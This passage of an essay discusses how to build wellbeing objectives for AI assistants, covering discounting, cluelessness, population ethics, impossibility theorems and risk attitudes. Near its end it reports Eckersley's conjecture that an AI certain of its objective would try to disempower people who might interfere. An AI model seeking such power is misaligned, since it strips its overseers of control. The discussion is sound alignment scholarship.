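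Longer studies tend not to be randomised. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to artificial characters, twice, about a year apart, and reports that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing. Only 439 of the original 1,182 people answered the second survey. People whose lives were already getting worse may also have turned to AI companions for that reason, although the researchers tried to correct for this.

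### A mode trained for the long term

Anderson and colleagues want providers to offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode trained and evaluated for long-term wellbeing. Users would also choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks the problem through with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the assistant disagrees, it would briefly explain why, and the user could overrule it.

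Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about another person's ambiguous romantic signals. Saying that the other person is probably busy may be a good reply on any one evening, and a rater who sees only that reply will approve. But repeating this reassurance over several weeks can stop the user from facing the situation honestly.

They propose several training signals that could catch this. The easiest is to score each reply for habits that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as encouraging the user to consider the other person's perspective, though researchers would first have to check that these habits lead to better outcomes. Predicting outcomes from partial conversations takes more work, and asking people later how things turned out takes the most. Researchers would use those later reports to train the model to prefer whole conversations that ended in greater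 clarity or less regret.

One objection is that long-term outcomes are too hard to measure and that trying would invite surveillance. Anderson and colleagues agree that measurement is difficult. They propose optional follow-ups that collect as little as possible, and reply that the current alternative is to train on engagement, which also shapes people's lives and which nobody audits. Engagement is a bad signal, but that doesn't mean follow-ups would be better. Even among the people Zhao and colleagues paid, a fifth dropped out before the final survey. Unpaid users would probably answer less often, and those an assistant had served worst might have stopped using it. These problems are a good reason to use follow-ups for evaluation first, and for training only once researchers have validated them, as Anderson and colleagues suggest.

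Critics could also object that a wellbeing mode imposes someone's values on users and could turn into coercion. The reply is that users choose the mode, see the reasons for any disagreement and can switch back. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults and labels could still steer people, and want outsiders to be able to check them. But even users who choose freely can turn the mode off as soon as they hear something unwelcome, and the AI then goes back to following their momentary preference. Preventing this would be paternalistic. A compromise might be to let users choose in advance a short delay before the mode switches off.

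Another objection is that better product design would be enough, without changing how models are trained. Anderson and colleagues answer that a model trained for approval would keep working against a coaching interface. Flourish is some evidence against this answer. It ran on ordinary OpenAI models with instructions written by psychologists, and its makers didn't retrain the models on users' data. This evidence is weak for the reasons above, but Anderson and colleagues don't report any trial of a model trained the way they propose.

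### Effects nobody can foresee

The effects of an action continue indefinitely, so any follow-up will miss some of them. If a reply keeps someone talking to an assistant for ten more minutes, that person might never meet the person they would have married, or might conceive at a different moment and so have a different child. That child's descendants could affect millions of people.

In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman on a whim. Adolf Hitler is one of her distant descendants. Lenman thinks a great many ordinary actions have similarly vast consequences, and that we can foresee only a tiny part of them. If he is right, a wellbeing function leaves out nearly everything that determines whether an action makes people better off overall.

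The usual reply is that unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation. They clearly don't cancel in fact, since it made an enormous difference that the woman lived. Suppose an action has a foreseeable benefit of 2 units, and its distant effects are equally likely to be a gain or a loss of 1,000,000. The expected total is still 2, so the distant effects shouldn't change the decision. Lenman doubts that ignorance entitles us to treat the two possibilities as equally likely. The reply also works only if the two probabilities are almost exactly equal. If the chance of a loss is 50.0002% and the chance of a gain is 49.9998%, the expected distant effect is −4 and the total falls to −2.

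Hilary Greaves, also a philosopher, argues in *Cluelessness* (2016) that the reply works for some decisions. Helping an elderly person across the road might set off a chain of events that ends in disaster, but so might not helping. You have no evidence that favours either possibility, so it is reasonable to treat them as equally likely. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness.

Greaves thinks other decisions are different. Giving money for bed nets that protect children from malaria saves lives, but it may also affect population size, economic growth and politics for generations. We have reasons to expect some of these effects to be good and others to be bad, and we don't know how to weigh them. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. In such cases nothing guarantees that the distant effects cancel out, so we can't ignore them.

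A single reply about what to cook for dinner is probably a case of simple cluelessness. A decision about how an assistant answers hundreds of millions of people is much more like the bed net case. If a design makes people slightly less likely to ask one another for help, it could affect friendships, marriages and births across a whole population, and these effects would be systematic rather than random.

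Greaves considers representing this kind of uncertainty with a range of probabilities instead of a single one. A wellbeing function that did so would give each action a range of scores, perhaps from −4 to +6, and could rank one action above another only if the first scored higher under every probability in the range. For large decisions, it might be able to rank very few actions. A builder could get a definite ranking by leaving out distant effects, but this would assume that those effects cancel out in the cases where we have least reason to think they do.

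## How much future wellbeing and future people should count

Leaving out distant effects gives them a weight of zero. Economists usually discount them instead, counting an effect for a little less with each year until it happens. At a rate of 3% a year, a benefit one year from now counts for 1/1.03 of the same benefit today, and a benefit two years from now counts for 1/1.03². A wellbeing function also needs a discount rate, even if that rate is zero.

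### Why economists discount

One reason to discount future benefits is that they might never arrive. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of dying out each year, there is only about a 90% chance that anyone will be alive to enjoy a benefit in a hundred years (0.999¹⁰⁰).

People will also probably be richer in the future, and an extra pound makes less difference to someone who already has more. This is a reason to count future money for less, but not future wellbeing.

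Pure time preference, by contrast, means giving wellbeing less weight only because it comes later. It is the controversial reason for discounting, since it applies even if the later people are certain to exist and are no richer than we are.

The Ramsey formula, named after Frank Ramsey, combines these reasons into one rate:

r = δ + ηg

Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, surveys the debate over each term:

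- r is the discount rate on consumption, meaning the goods and services people use. A small project that costs us consumption now is worth doing only if its yearly return is higher than r.
- δ is the discount rate on wellbeing itself. Strictly, it stands for pure time preference, but many economists also use it to cover the risk of extinction.
- g is the yearly growth in average consumption per person.
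- η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the wellbeing they get from an extra pound. If η is 2, it cuts that wellbeing to a quarter.

A function that works in units of wellbeing should leave out ηg, the wealth discount, because including it would count the effect of rising incomes twice. The Treasury's estimate of how life satisfaction rises with income implies that an extra £1,000 a year is worth about 0.096 points to someone on £20,000 and 0.048 points to someone on £40,000. If incomes grow at 2% a year, they double in 35 years, so a function that forecasts life satisfaction will already count the later £1,000 for half as much. Applying the wealth discount as well would halve it again, to 0.024 points.

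Someone might want η to reflect extra concern for the worse off, as well as the fact that extra money benefits people less as they get richer. A builder can include that concern by weighting people according to how well off they are, regardless of when they live. In *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, Tarsney points out that the growth argument uses time as a stand-in for rising wealth, and he considers discount rates a poor stand-in for what matters. Some people in 2100 may be poorer than many people today, but a discount based on the date would treat them as rich.

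The survival term can also cause double counting if the system's forecasts already include the chance that people die or humanity goes extinct. In that case, δ should exclude that chance, which leaves pure time preference as the only discount to debate.

### A century away

The best-known dispute over δ followed the Stern Review, a 2006 study of climate change led by the economist Nicholas Stern for the British government. The review set δ at 0.1% a year, which Greaves notes was for the risk of extinction, not pure time preference. In *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006), the economist William Nordhaus preferred a rate that starts at 3% and declines to about 1% over 300 years. He has since moved closer to Stern. In *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2023), Barrage and Nordhaus cut the rate in their climate model from 1.5% to 1%. According to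 Oxera's *A formula for success* (2020), the UK government's figure in 2020 was 0.5%, the median answer in a survey of experts.

The weight on wellbeing after t years is 1/(1 + δ)ᵗ, which gives the following weights after a century:

| Rate | δ per year | Weight after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stern Review | 0.1% | 0.90 |
| UK government, 2020 | 0.5% | 0.61 |
| Barrage and Nordhaus | 1% | 0.37 |
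| Nordhaus's starting rate, held constant | 3% | 0.05 |

The gap widens over longer periods. Suppose an action produces one unit of wellbeing a year, starting in 200 years and continuing for ever. That stream is worth about 820 units today at a discount rate of 0.1%, but less than a tenth of a unit at a constant 3%.

Nordhaus chose his rate to fit market data, but many combinations of δ and η fit that data equally well, so it can't determine δ on its own. In one of his illustrations, capital returns 5% a year and consumption grows by 2%. The Ramsey formula then gives a δ of 3% if η is 1, and zero if η is 2.5.

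In a climate model, a change in δ can be offset by a change in η. When Nordhaus lowered δ to 0.1% in his own model, the best carbon price for 2005 rose from about $17 to $159 per ton of carbon. When he also raised η to 2.25, so that the model again matched actual savings and returns, the price fell back to about $20. A wellbeing function can't adjust η to offset δ, because it has already used the falling value of money to convert consumption into wellbeing. So a builder who borrowed a δ of 3% from a climate model would be taking only one of two numbers that economists chose together. Barrage and Nordhaus explain that their latest cut to δ reflects lower market interest rates, which aren't evidence that people born in 2100 matter more than we thought.

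### Should wellbeing count for less because it is later?

Greaves's basic argument against pure time preference is that the value of curing someone's headache doesn't depend on what year it is. She lists Ramsey and Sidgwick among the many writers who have taken this kind of impartiality as a starting point.

She adds an argument about Sarah, who could live in this century or the next. Suppose Sarah would be slightly better off living later and nobody else would be affected. Living later is better for Sarah and worse for no one, so it seems better overall. But if Sarah's lifetime wellbeing would be 50 now or 51 a century later, a δ of 1% reduces the 51 to about 19, and the function ranks the earlier life higher even though it is worse for Sarah.

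Pure time preference also has odd implications for the past. If the discount applies to past and future dates alike, then at a δ of 1% a death a century ago was about 2.7 times as bad as a death today. Discounting only the future avoids this, but then our judgements change as time passes. In Greaves's example, Ben gives a doughnut 60% less weight for each day he has to wait, so on Monday he prefers one doughnut on Tuesday to two on Wednesday. By Wednesday neither option is in the future, so he counts every doughnut equally and regrets his choice, as he could have predicted on Monday.

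Defenders of pure time preference reply that morality doesn't require complete impartiality. We may favour our own children over strangers, so perhaps we may favour our own generation over later ones. Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit answered that equal value doesn't imply a duty to produce as much value as possible, so we can count future wellbeing equally without having to give up everything for it. For an AI, this suggests that any limit on sacrifice belongs in the rule for choosing actions, and the wellbeing score can stay impartial. A steady discount is also an odd way to represent special ties, since we have no closer tie to people in 2300 than to people in 2400.

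The worry about sacrifice is serious, though. The economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that, under fairly plausible assumptions, a δ of zero would require us to save more than two thirds of our income for future people. Nordhaus found that Stern's assumptions, applied to the whole economy, would cut current consumption by about 14%. The beneficiaries would be much richer than we are. The Stern Review projected that average consumption would rise from $7,600 in 2006 to $94,000 in 2200. But if the sacrifice seems unfair because future people will be richer, the remedy is a higher η, as some economists have proposed, rather than pure time preference, which would reduce the weight of future people even if they were poor.

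Another of Nordhaus's examples depends less on wealth. Suppose scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate that will reduce output by 0.01% every year from 2200 onwards. On Stern's assumptions, it would be worth paying about 15% of a year's world consumption today to remove it, which Nordhaus considers absurd. The figure is so large because the tiny loss never ends. It may seem absurd largely because we doubt that anyone could forecast such a loss, or suspect that people in 2150 could fix it more cheaply. Those doubts belong in the probabilities we assign. If we knew that the loss would continue for thousands of years and that only we could prevent it, a large payment would seem much less strange.

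If the future is infinite, the undiscounted sum of wellbeing may be infinite or have no definite value, and then the function can't use it to compare actions. Discounting solves this problem as long as wellbeing at each time has an upper limit. But the economist Partha Dasgupta pointed out that any positive discount rate is enough, however small, so the problem doesn't justify a rate like 1% or 3%.

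The remaining argument for discounting is that people discount their own future wellbeing, and perhaps a democratic government should respect that. *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus* gives the usual reply that impatience about our own lives doesn't justify discounting the lives of later generations. Future people also can't vote. An AI trained on the choices of people alive today would have the same bias toward the present unless its designers corrected for it.

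The case for setting δ to zero and accounting for survival risk in the forecasts seems stronger than the case for a positive δ. However, a δ of zero makes the function very sensitive to guesses about the far future, including tiny chances of vast outcomes.

### Discounting the student's later years

For decisions about one person's next few years, the disputed rates hardly matter. Suppose each year counts for β times as much as the year before. Taking the course costs the student 2 points in the first year and gains an expected 1.1 points in each of the next three, so its advantage over staying put is

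−2 + 1.1(β + β² + β³).

With no discounting (β = 1), the advantage over staying put is the 1.3 points calculated earlier. At a discount rate of 3% a year (β ≈ 0.97), it is still about 1.1 points. It falls to zero at about 30% a year (β ≈ 0.77), and at higher rates staying put is better.

No rate in the table above is close to this. A system trained on impatient people's choices could still learn such a rate, and would then advise against the course. Like Ben, the student might later count all four years equally and regret following the advice.

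### Actions that change who exists

The discussion so far assumes that the same people will exist whatever the system does. But a health system that funds fertility treatment, or a design that affects how many couples meet, changes who will be born. Greaves notes that the standard discounting framework takes population size as given, and that using its formula to compare populations of different sizes commits us to a controversial view about them.

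A function that scores actions by how much better or worse off they leave people has trouble with actions that change who is born. Suppose an action leads a couple to have a child with a lifetime wellbeing of 4, when they would otherwise have had a different child with a wellbeing of 7. The first child isn't worse off, because she would otherwise never have existed, and the second child doesn't exist to be worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. If the function only compares each person's life with and without the action, it will miss the difference between 4 and 7. To count that difference, it has to compare whole outcomes.

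When the number of people also changes, the function needs a rule for comparing populations of different sizes. The total view adds up everyone's lifetime wellbeing. The average view divides that total by the number of people. The critical-level view sets a critical level above neutral and adds up how far each person's lifetime wellbeing is above or below it, so an extra life improves the outcome only if its wellbeing is above that level.

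The table applies all three to the same four populations. Zero is the neutral level, and the critical level is 5.

| Population | Total | Average | Critical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 100 people at 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 500 |
| B: A plus 100 people at 4 | 1,400 | 7 | 400 |
| C: A plus one person at −50 | 950 | 9.4 | 445 |
| Z: 10,000 people at 0.2 | 2,000 | 0.2 | −48,000 |

The total view ranks Z first, although everyone in Z has a life barely worth living. It implies that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

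The average and critical-level views rank A first, but both rank C above B, which implies that adding one person in torment is better than adding 100 people whose lives are well worth living. The average view can also count added misery as an improvement. If 100 people are at −10, adding another 100 at −9 raises the average to −9.5. The critical-level view avoids that mistake, but it still ranks an enormous population at 5.1 above a small one at 10. Whether this is repugnant depends on how good a life at 5.1 is.

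Combining the total and average views doesn't help much. Suppose we add 200 times the average wellbeing to the total. A then scores 3,000 and Z scores 2,040, so A ranks higher. But if we double the number of people in Z and keep their average wellbeing the same, Z scores 4,040 and ranks above A.

### An impossibility theorem

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems showing that no ranking of populations can satisfy a set of conditions that each look reasonable. The computer scientist Peter Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, describes one with four conditions:

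- Quality: at least one perfectly equal population with very high wellbeing is at least as good as any population of people whose lives are barely worth living.
- Dominance addition: making everyone who already exists better off, while also adding people with lives worth living, doesn't make things worse.
- Inequality aversion: take any group at a high level and choose two lower levels. If enough other people are at the lowest level, it is at least as good to put everybody at the middle level instead.
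- Egalitarian dominance: if two perfectly equal populations are the same size, the one whose members are better off is better.

To see why they conflict, suppose that Quality holds for 100 people at 10. If we raise these people to 11 and add 20,000 others at 0.1, the result is no worse, by dominance addition. If we then put all 20,100 people at 0.2, the result is at least as good, by inequality aversion. If 20,000 extra people aren't enough for this step, some larger number will be. Raising everyone to 0.3 is better still, by egalitarian dominance. So a large population at 0.3 is better than 100 people at 10, which contradicts Quality.

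Each view in the table violates at least one condition. The total view violates Quality. The average and critical-level views violate dominance addition, because they count the 20,000 extra lives as making things worse.

### Should an AI have a single, certain ranking?

Eckersley concludes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have an objective function in the strict mathematical sense, which ranks every pair of outcomes. One of his examples is a system that allocates doctors' time, laboratory tests and money, and so has to trade off people's lifespans, quality of life and fertility. His objection also applies to a function trained on human feedback if it still ranks every pair of outcomes. Such a function might also favour people who exist now, since only they can give feedback.

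He proposes two alternatives. One is a partial ranking, in which the system can judge that two outcomes aren't equally good but that neither is better. The ranking has to leave at least two of the comparisons in the proof above open. If it leaves open only whether the large population at 0.3 is better than the original 100 people, the other steps still imply that the large population is better.

The other alternative is to give each comparison a probability, such as a 70% chance that A is better than B. Arrhenius's theorem limits this too, because every complete ranking violates at least one of the four conditions. The probabilities of violating them must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one condition must have at least a 25% chance of being violated. The system could then take the action most likely to be best if its probability exceeds the runner-up's by a set margin, and otherwise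 ask a person.

The theorems constrain every decision-maker, including a hospital manager who consistently ranks outcomes, who will also violate one of the conditions. Eckersley accepts that bureaucracies face the same conflicts and that human supervisors' choices reflect them. Handing a hard case to a person therefore doesn't resolve it, and if the system does nothing, that is also a choice with consequences. Eckersley concedes that a system with uncertain objectives will sometimes violate the conditions, but claims that it won't systematically sacrifice the same values.

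This is a reasonable argument for caution in a system that makes the same kind of decision millions of times, because a flaw in a fixed ranking would affect all of them. The argument is weaker for an assistant helping a student choose a course, because the theorem depends on adding people and the student's choice has no foreseeable effect on how many people exist.

Eckersley also suspects that moral certainty makes powerful AI systems dangerous. He conjectures that a system that is certain of its open-ended objective will almost always try to disempower others who might interfere, and that a system that is uncertain of its objective won't, unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives. He doesn't prove either conjecture. Uncertainty might not help if gaining power would serve all the objectives the system considers possible.

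Some philosophers would rather keep a complete ranking and accept the repugnant conclusion, which Michael Huemer defended in 2008. The four-step proof can support this position, because if we are more confident in dominance addition, inequality aversion and egalitarian dominance than in Quality, we should reject Quality. Our intuitions about Z may also be unreliable, because nobody can picture the difference between ten thousand lives and ten billion, and we easily imagine a life barely worth living as a bad one.

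Eckersley replies that it would be irresponsible to build any of these conclusions into an AI while there is so much uncertainty and no political agreement about them. Another reason for caution is that nobody knows exactly where the neutral level lies. If it is 0.3 points higher than the table assumes, A's total falls only from 1,000 to 970, but Z's falls from 2,000 to −1,000. A system that created Z based on the original figures would have created people whose lives were bad for them.

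## Scoring an uncertain outcome for one person

The student's choice is a gamble, even though it doesn't affect who exists. Staying put gives 24 points over four years for certain. Taking the course gives 28 with probability 0.7 and 19 with probability 0.3. The course has a higher expected total, 25.3, but a student who dreads ending up with 19 might prefer to stay put.

Expected value takes no account of how far apart the possible outcomes are. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, give three bets that all have an expected value of about 4.5:

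- A fair coin pays 10 on heads and costs 1 on tails.
- A fair coin pays 1,000,010 on heads and costs 1,000,001 on tails.
- One ball in a million pays about 5.5 million, and every other ball costs 1.

If these are points of wellbeing, a system that maximises expected wellbeing scores the bets equally, but almost everyone would prefer one of them. Someone is risk-averse about a quantity if they would rather have an amount of it for certain than a gamble with the same expected amount. Most people are risk-averse about money, but it is less clear whether they are, or should be, risk-averse about wellbeing itself.

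### Two numbers called utility

Whether expected wellbeing needs adjusting depends on what the wellbeing numbers measure. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's choices among gambles are consistent in certain ways, we can use those choices to give each outcome a number, called its von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. The person then always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

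To find the student's utilities, we can set the unsuccessful course at 0 and the successful one at 1, then ask what chance of success would make the course as attractive as staying put. If the student says 80%, staying put has a utility of 0.8. On the wellbeing scale, however, staying put (24) is only about 0.56 of the way from the unsuccessful course (19) to the successful one (28), since 5 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.56.

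Bernoulli's hypothesis rules out this gap. The hypothesis, which Broome (1992) discusses in *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good*, is that the best prospect is the one with the highest expected good. If it is true, and the student judges their own good correctly, staying put is 0.8 of the way from the worst outcome to the best, so the scores of 19, 24 and 28 are wrongly spaced. If it is false, the scores can be spaced correctly even if the student reasonably demands an 80% chance.

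The student might also be mistaken about what is good for them. Broome's *Weighing goods* (1991) allows for this by distinguishing a person's good from their preferences.

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected to equating von Neumann–Morgenstern utility with wellbeing, because wellbeing seems to have a scale of its own. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, replies that before decision theory the word "wellbeing" probably didn't refer to one exact quantity. People could agree on which outcomes were better for someone even if the word's meaning didn't determine how much better they were. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is one legitimate way to define how much better, so on her view the dispute is largely about words.

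Broome thinks we can justify Bernoulli's hypothesis by looking at how we weigh good in other contexts, such as across times. Roughly, if the same scale gives the right answers both when we add up a person's years and when we average over uncertain outcomes, we have a good reason to call it the scale of wellbeing. The student's scores already have to add up over four years. But this reason is only as strong as the case for adding up years, and people who care about the shape of a life reject that case.

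How a builder handles risk should depend on where the wellbeing numbers came from. If they came from choices among gambles, they already include people's attitudes to risk. Dietrich (2025) describes utility as a hybrid of welfare and the attitude to risk in welfare, so adjusting it again for risk would count the same caution twice. If the numbers came from survey answers, as with WELLBYs, the spacing between them doesn't come from choices among gambles, and taking their expected value is a further assumption.

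Maximising expected wellbeing often accounts for risk aversion about money without any adjustment. Suppose someone can choose between a certain income of £38,000 and a fifty-fifty chance of £20,000 or £60,000. The gamble has the higher expected income, at £40,000. But if life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, as the Treasury assumes, the gamble is only as good as a certain income of about £34,600, so a person who maximised expected wellbeing would take the £38,000.

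The falling value of each extra dollar can't explain all the caution people show. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that if that falling value makes someone refuse a fifty-fifty bet to lose $100 or gain $110, however rich they are, they must also refuse a fifty-fifty bet to lose $1,000 or gain any amount of money. Almost nobody is that cautious. Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, takes the theorem as strong evidence that plausible levels of risk aversion have some further source.

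That source could be either an attitude to risk itself or a mistake. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe experiments by Charles Holt and Susan Laury in which between 56% and 81% of participants were risk-averse, depending on the condition. In one version the largest prize was $3.85, too small to change how much anyone values an extra dollar.

### Three ways to adjust for risk

The simplest adjustment is to transform each wellbeing total before averaging:

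V = p₁v(w₁) + p₂v(w₂) + …,

where w₁, w₂ and so on are the possible totals and v is a concave function, meaning that each further point of wellbeing adds less than the one before. With v(w) = √w, the course scores 0.7 × √28 + 0.3 × √19 ≈ 5.01. Squaring this gives 25.1, the certain total that would be just as good. It is above 24, so the course still wins. Even the much more cautious v(w) = −1/w makes the course worth about 24.5.

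This method's result depends on the neutral level and on how much of the student's life the function includes, neither of which affects the expected-value comparison. If the neutral level were 4.75 a year, the totals above neutral would be 9, 0 and 5, and the square root would make the course worth 4.41, which is less than 5. If the rest of the student's life adds another 360 points whatever the student chooses, the square root is almost a straight line over the relevant range, and the course is worth 25.29, hardly less than its expected value.

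The philosopher Lara Buchak adjusts the probabilities instead. Her rule, risk-weighted expected utility, ranks the outcomes from worst to best. It starts with the worst total, which the person is sure to reach, and adds each possible improvement:

R = w₁ + r(P₂)(w₂ − w₁) + r(P₃)(w₃ − w₂) + …,

where P₂ is the probability of getting at least w₂, and so on. The function r represents the person's attitude to risk. *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) gives her conditions on it: r is continuous, always increases, and satisfies r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives the ordinary expected value.

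The student is sure of 19 points and has a 0.7 chance of 9 more. With r(p) = p², one of Buchak's examples, that chance counts as 0.49, so the course scores 19 + 0.49 × 9 = 23.41 and loses. With this r, a gamble's score is the average result of playing it twice, independently, and keeping the worse outcome. The student would get 28 only if both attempts paid off, which has a probability of 0.49.

The same rule scores the three bets above at 1.75 for the small coin toss, about −500,000 for the huge one and about −1 for the lottery. Unlike the square root, Buchak's rule gives the same ranking wherever the neutral level lies.

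Conditional value at risk, which people who manage financial risk also call expected shortfall, ignores everything except the worst cases. For a chosen fraction α, it is the average outcome in the worst α of cases:

C = (1/α) ∫ q(s) ds, from s = 0 to s = α,

where q(s) is the total reached a fraction s of the way up from the worst case to the best. If α is 0.3, the worst 30% of cases are exactly those where the course doesn't pay off, so the course scores 19 and loses. If α is 0.5, the worst half also includes some successes, and the score is (0.3 × 19 + 0.2 × 28) ÷ 0.5 = 22.6.

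Conditional value at risk has the form of Buchak's rule, with an r that stays at zero until p reaches 1 − α and then rises in a straight line to 1. This breaks her condition that r always increases, and it has the strange consequence that improving the best outcome may not change the score. With α at 0.3, for example, the course would still score 19 if success were worth 280 points instead of 28. This conflicts with the starting point of *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an introduction to decision theory, which is that an adequate rule should consider all the outcomes an act might have.

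The table shows how much the choice of rule matters. The last column gives the chance of success at which the course and staying put would score the same.

| Rule | Certain total as good as the course | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wellbeing | 25.3 | 56% |
| Square root | 25.1 | 58% |
| Buchak's rule, r(p) = p² | 23.4 | 75% |
| Worst 30% of cases | 19 | 87% |

### The case for keeping to the expected value

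The main formal argument against Buchak's rule relies on the independence axiom. If you prefer one option to another, and we add the same chance of the same third outcome to both, the axiom requires you to keep your preference. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described choices where most people violate it. Following Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, we can present them as a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

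| Bet | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

A and B pay the same on tickets 12–100, and so do C and D. If we ignore those tickets, choosing between A and B is the same as choosing between C and D. Yet most people prefer A to B and D to C. Someone with both preferences can't be maximising expected utility, whatever utilities they assign to the prizes.

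Buchak's rule allows both preferences. If $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and r(p) = p², then bet A scores 1 and B scores 0.99, while C scores 0.012 and D scores 0.02. Buchak defends such preferences as rational. Two people can value the same things equally but pursue them differently, because one thinks it better to guarantee something moderately good and the other to make something very good possible. A guarantee is a feature of the whole bet, so comparing the bets one column at a time doesn't reveal that A has one and C doesn't.

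This is a good answer to the charge that the Allais preferences are simply confused. It is less helpful with plans that unfold over time. Suppose the student is waiting to hear about a scholarship. There is a 50% chance of getting it, and it would lead to a total of 28. Otherwise the student must choose between the course and staying put, as before. With r(p) = p², the two possible plans score as follows:

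- Stay put if the scholarship falls through: 24 + 0.5² × 4 = 25.
- Take the course if the scholarship falls through: 19 + 0.85² × 9 ≈ 25.5.

The rule therefore recommends planning to take the course. But once the student has lost the scholarship, the course scores 23.41 and staying put scores 24, so the rule recommends abandoning the plan, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Conditional value at risk has the same problem in this example if α is 0.5. Expected wellbeing is higher for the course both before and after the loss, and the square root also gives consistent plans, because it still takes an expected value.

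A defender of Buchak's rule can reply that the student could either stick to the original plan or foresee the change of mind and choose only among plans they will carry out. A student who does the latter settles for 25 instead of 25.5. If students are meant to stick to their plans, an adviser would, oddly, recommend the course to a student who had once hoped for a scholarship but recommend staying put to a student with identical prospects who had never applied.

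Buchak's rule can also penalise a coin toss between equally good options. A certain total of 23.41 and the course have the same score, but a coin toss between them scores only about 22.7. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss an alternative by Bottomley and Williamson that avoids this by giving less weight to outcomes with higher values instead of changing the probabilities. If we apply their working example, which they designed for money, to the student's totals, the course is worth about 25.2. Theorists are still revising such rules, and Easwaran's *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (2026) extends Buchak's.

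A more practical argument for expected value is that gains and losses tend to even out when someone makes many similar choices. Clatterbuck and colleagues consider a coin toss that pays $1,000 on heads and loses $750 on tails. Many people would refuse a single toss but accept a hundred. The expected gain from a hundred tosses is $12,500, with only about a 7% chance of losing money. Under Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², the hundred tosses are worth accepting if they are scored together, at roughly +$7,600, but not if they are scored one at a time, at −$312.50 each.

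An assistant that makes thousands of small decisions for one user is in much the same position. If it is cautious about each decision separately, the user will end up worse off than if it applied the same caution to the user's life as a whole. But the argument doesn't help the student, who will probably make a choice like this only once or twice.

### Whose attitude to risk?

Clatterbuck and colleagues take from the philosopher Johanna Thoma three views about making risky decisions on someone else's behalf. On the deferential view, the decision-maker should adopt the other person's attitude to risk as far as possible. On the required view, some particular attitude is correct regardless of what either of them thinks. On the permissive view, the decision-maker may adopt any reasonable attitude, including their own.

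The choice depends partly on why attitudes to risk matter. Suppose a financial adviser stakes a cautious client's retirement savings on a wild bet, which happens to pay slightly more than a safe investment would have. The client has lost nothing of value if caution is only a strategy for getting money, but has a complaint if they also care about not having their savings put in danger.

Some of this concern belongs in the wellbeing score itself. If worrying about the outcome of the course would lower the student's score by more than 1.3 points, staying put already has the higher expected total. Applying Buchak's rule because the student hates worrying would then count the worry twice.

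Deferring to users avoids overruling them about their own lives, but their attitudes to risk can change with how the options are described. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the descriptions mentioned lives saved, 72% chose the certain option, but 78% chose the gamble when the descriptions mentioned deaths. An assistant could likewise get opposite answers from the student by describing the 28 as a possible gain over staying put or the 19 as a possible loss.

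Avoiding risk at each step can also leave people with the poor final result they wanted to avoid. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce hypothetical figures from the broker Charles Schwab for $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014. A conservative portfolio would have grown to about $390,000 and an aggressive one to about $892,000, but the maximum loss would have been 14% for the conservative portfolio and 44% for the aggressive one. Someone who feared both being poor in retirement and every fall in the market would be giving an AI conflicting goals.

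When a user's attitude to risk is unknown, Buchak recommends assuming the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason. Her example is a driver who finds that the back seatbelts in a shared car are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive them without seatbelts, but not to repair the seatbelts and arrive late. Most of us think about physical danger this way.

Clatterbuck and colleagues object that missing out on a benefit can be as bad as suffering a loss, and that treating losses as worse already assumes a strong form of risk aversion. The student's numbers partly support this. Wrongly advising a risk-neutral student to stay put loses 1.3 points, while wrongly recommending the course to a student who follows Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² loses only 0.59 points by that student's own measure. But for a student who cared only about the worst 30% of cases, recommending the course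 would lose 5 points. So a cautious default depends heavily on which attitudes to risk count as "within reason".

Clatterbuck and colleagues compare proxy AI systems, which copy the user's attitude to risk, with a menu of ready-made systems whose attitudes developers have set and tested. They favour the menu in many contexts, because current methods for measuring individual attitudes are unreliable and some users would choose reckless settings. For users who don't choose from the menu, the system could use people's average attitude to risk, adapting a proposal Dietrich makes for society as a whole.

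A menu suits a system that books flights or invests money without asking each time. It is less suitable for advising the student, because the assistant can ask the student directly. The assistant can give the forecasts (a 70% chance of doing clearly better over the four years and a 30% chance of doing clearly worse) and let the student decide how much the bad case matters. For frequent small decisions that nobody wants to review, the argument about repeated bets favours plain expected wellbeing. A cautious default makes most sense for large decisions where the user can't be consulted and might not be able to recover from a bad outcome.

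### How language models respond to risk

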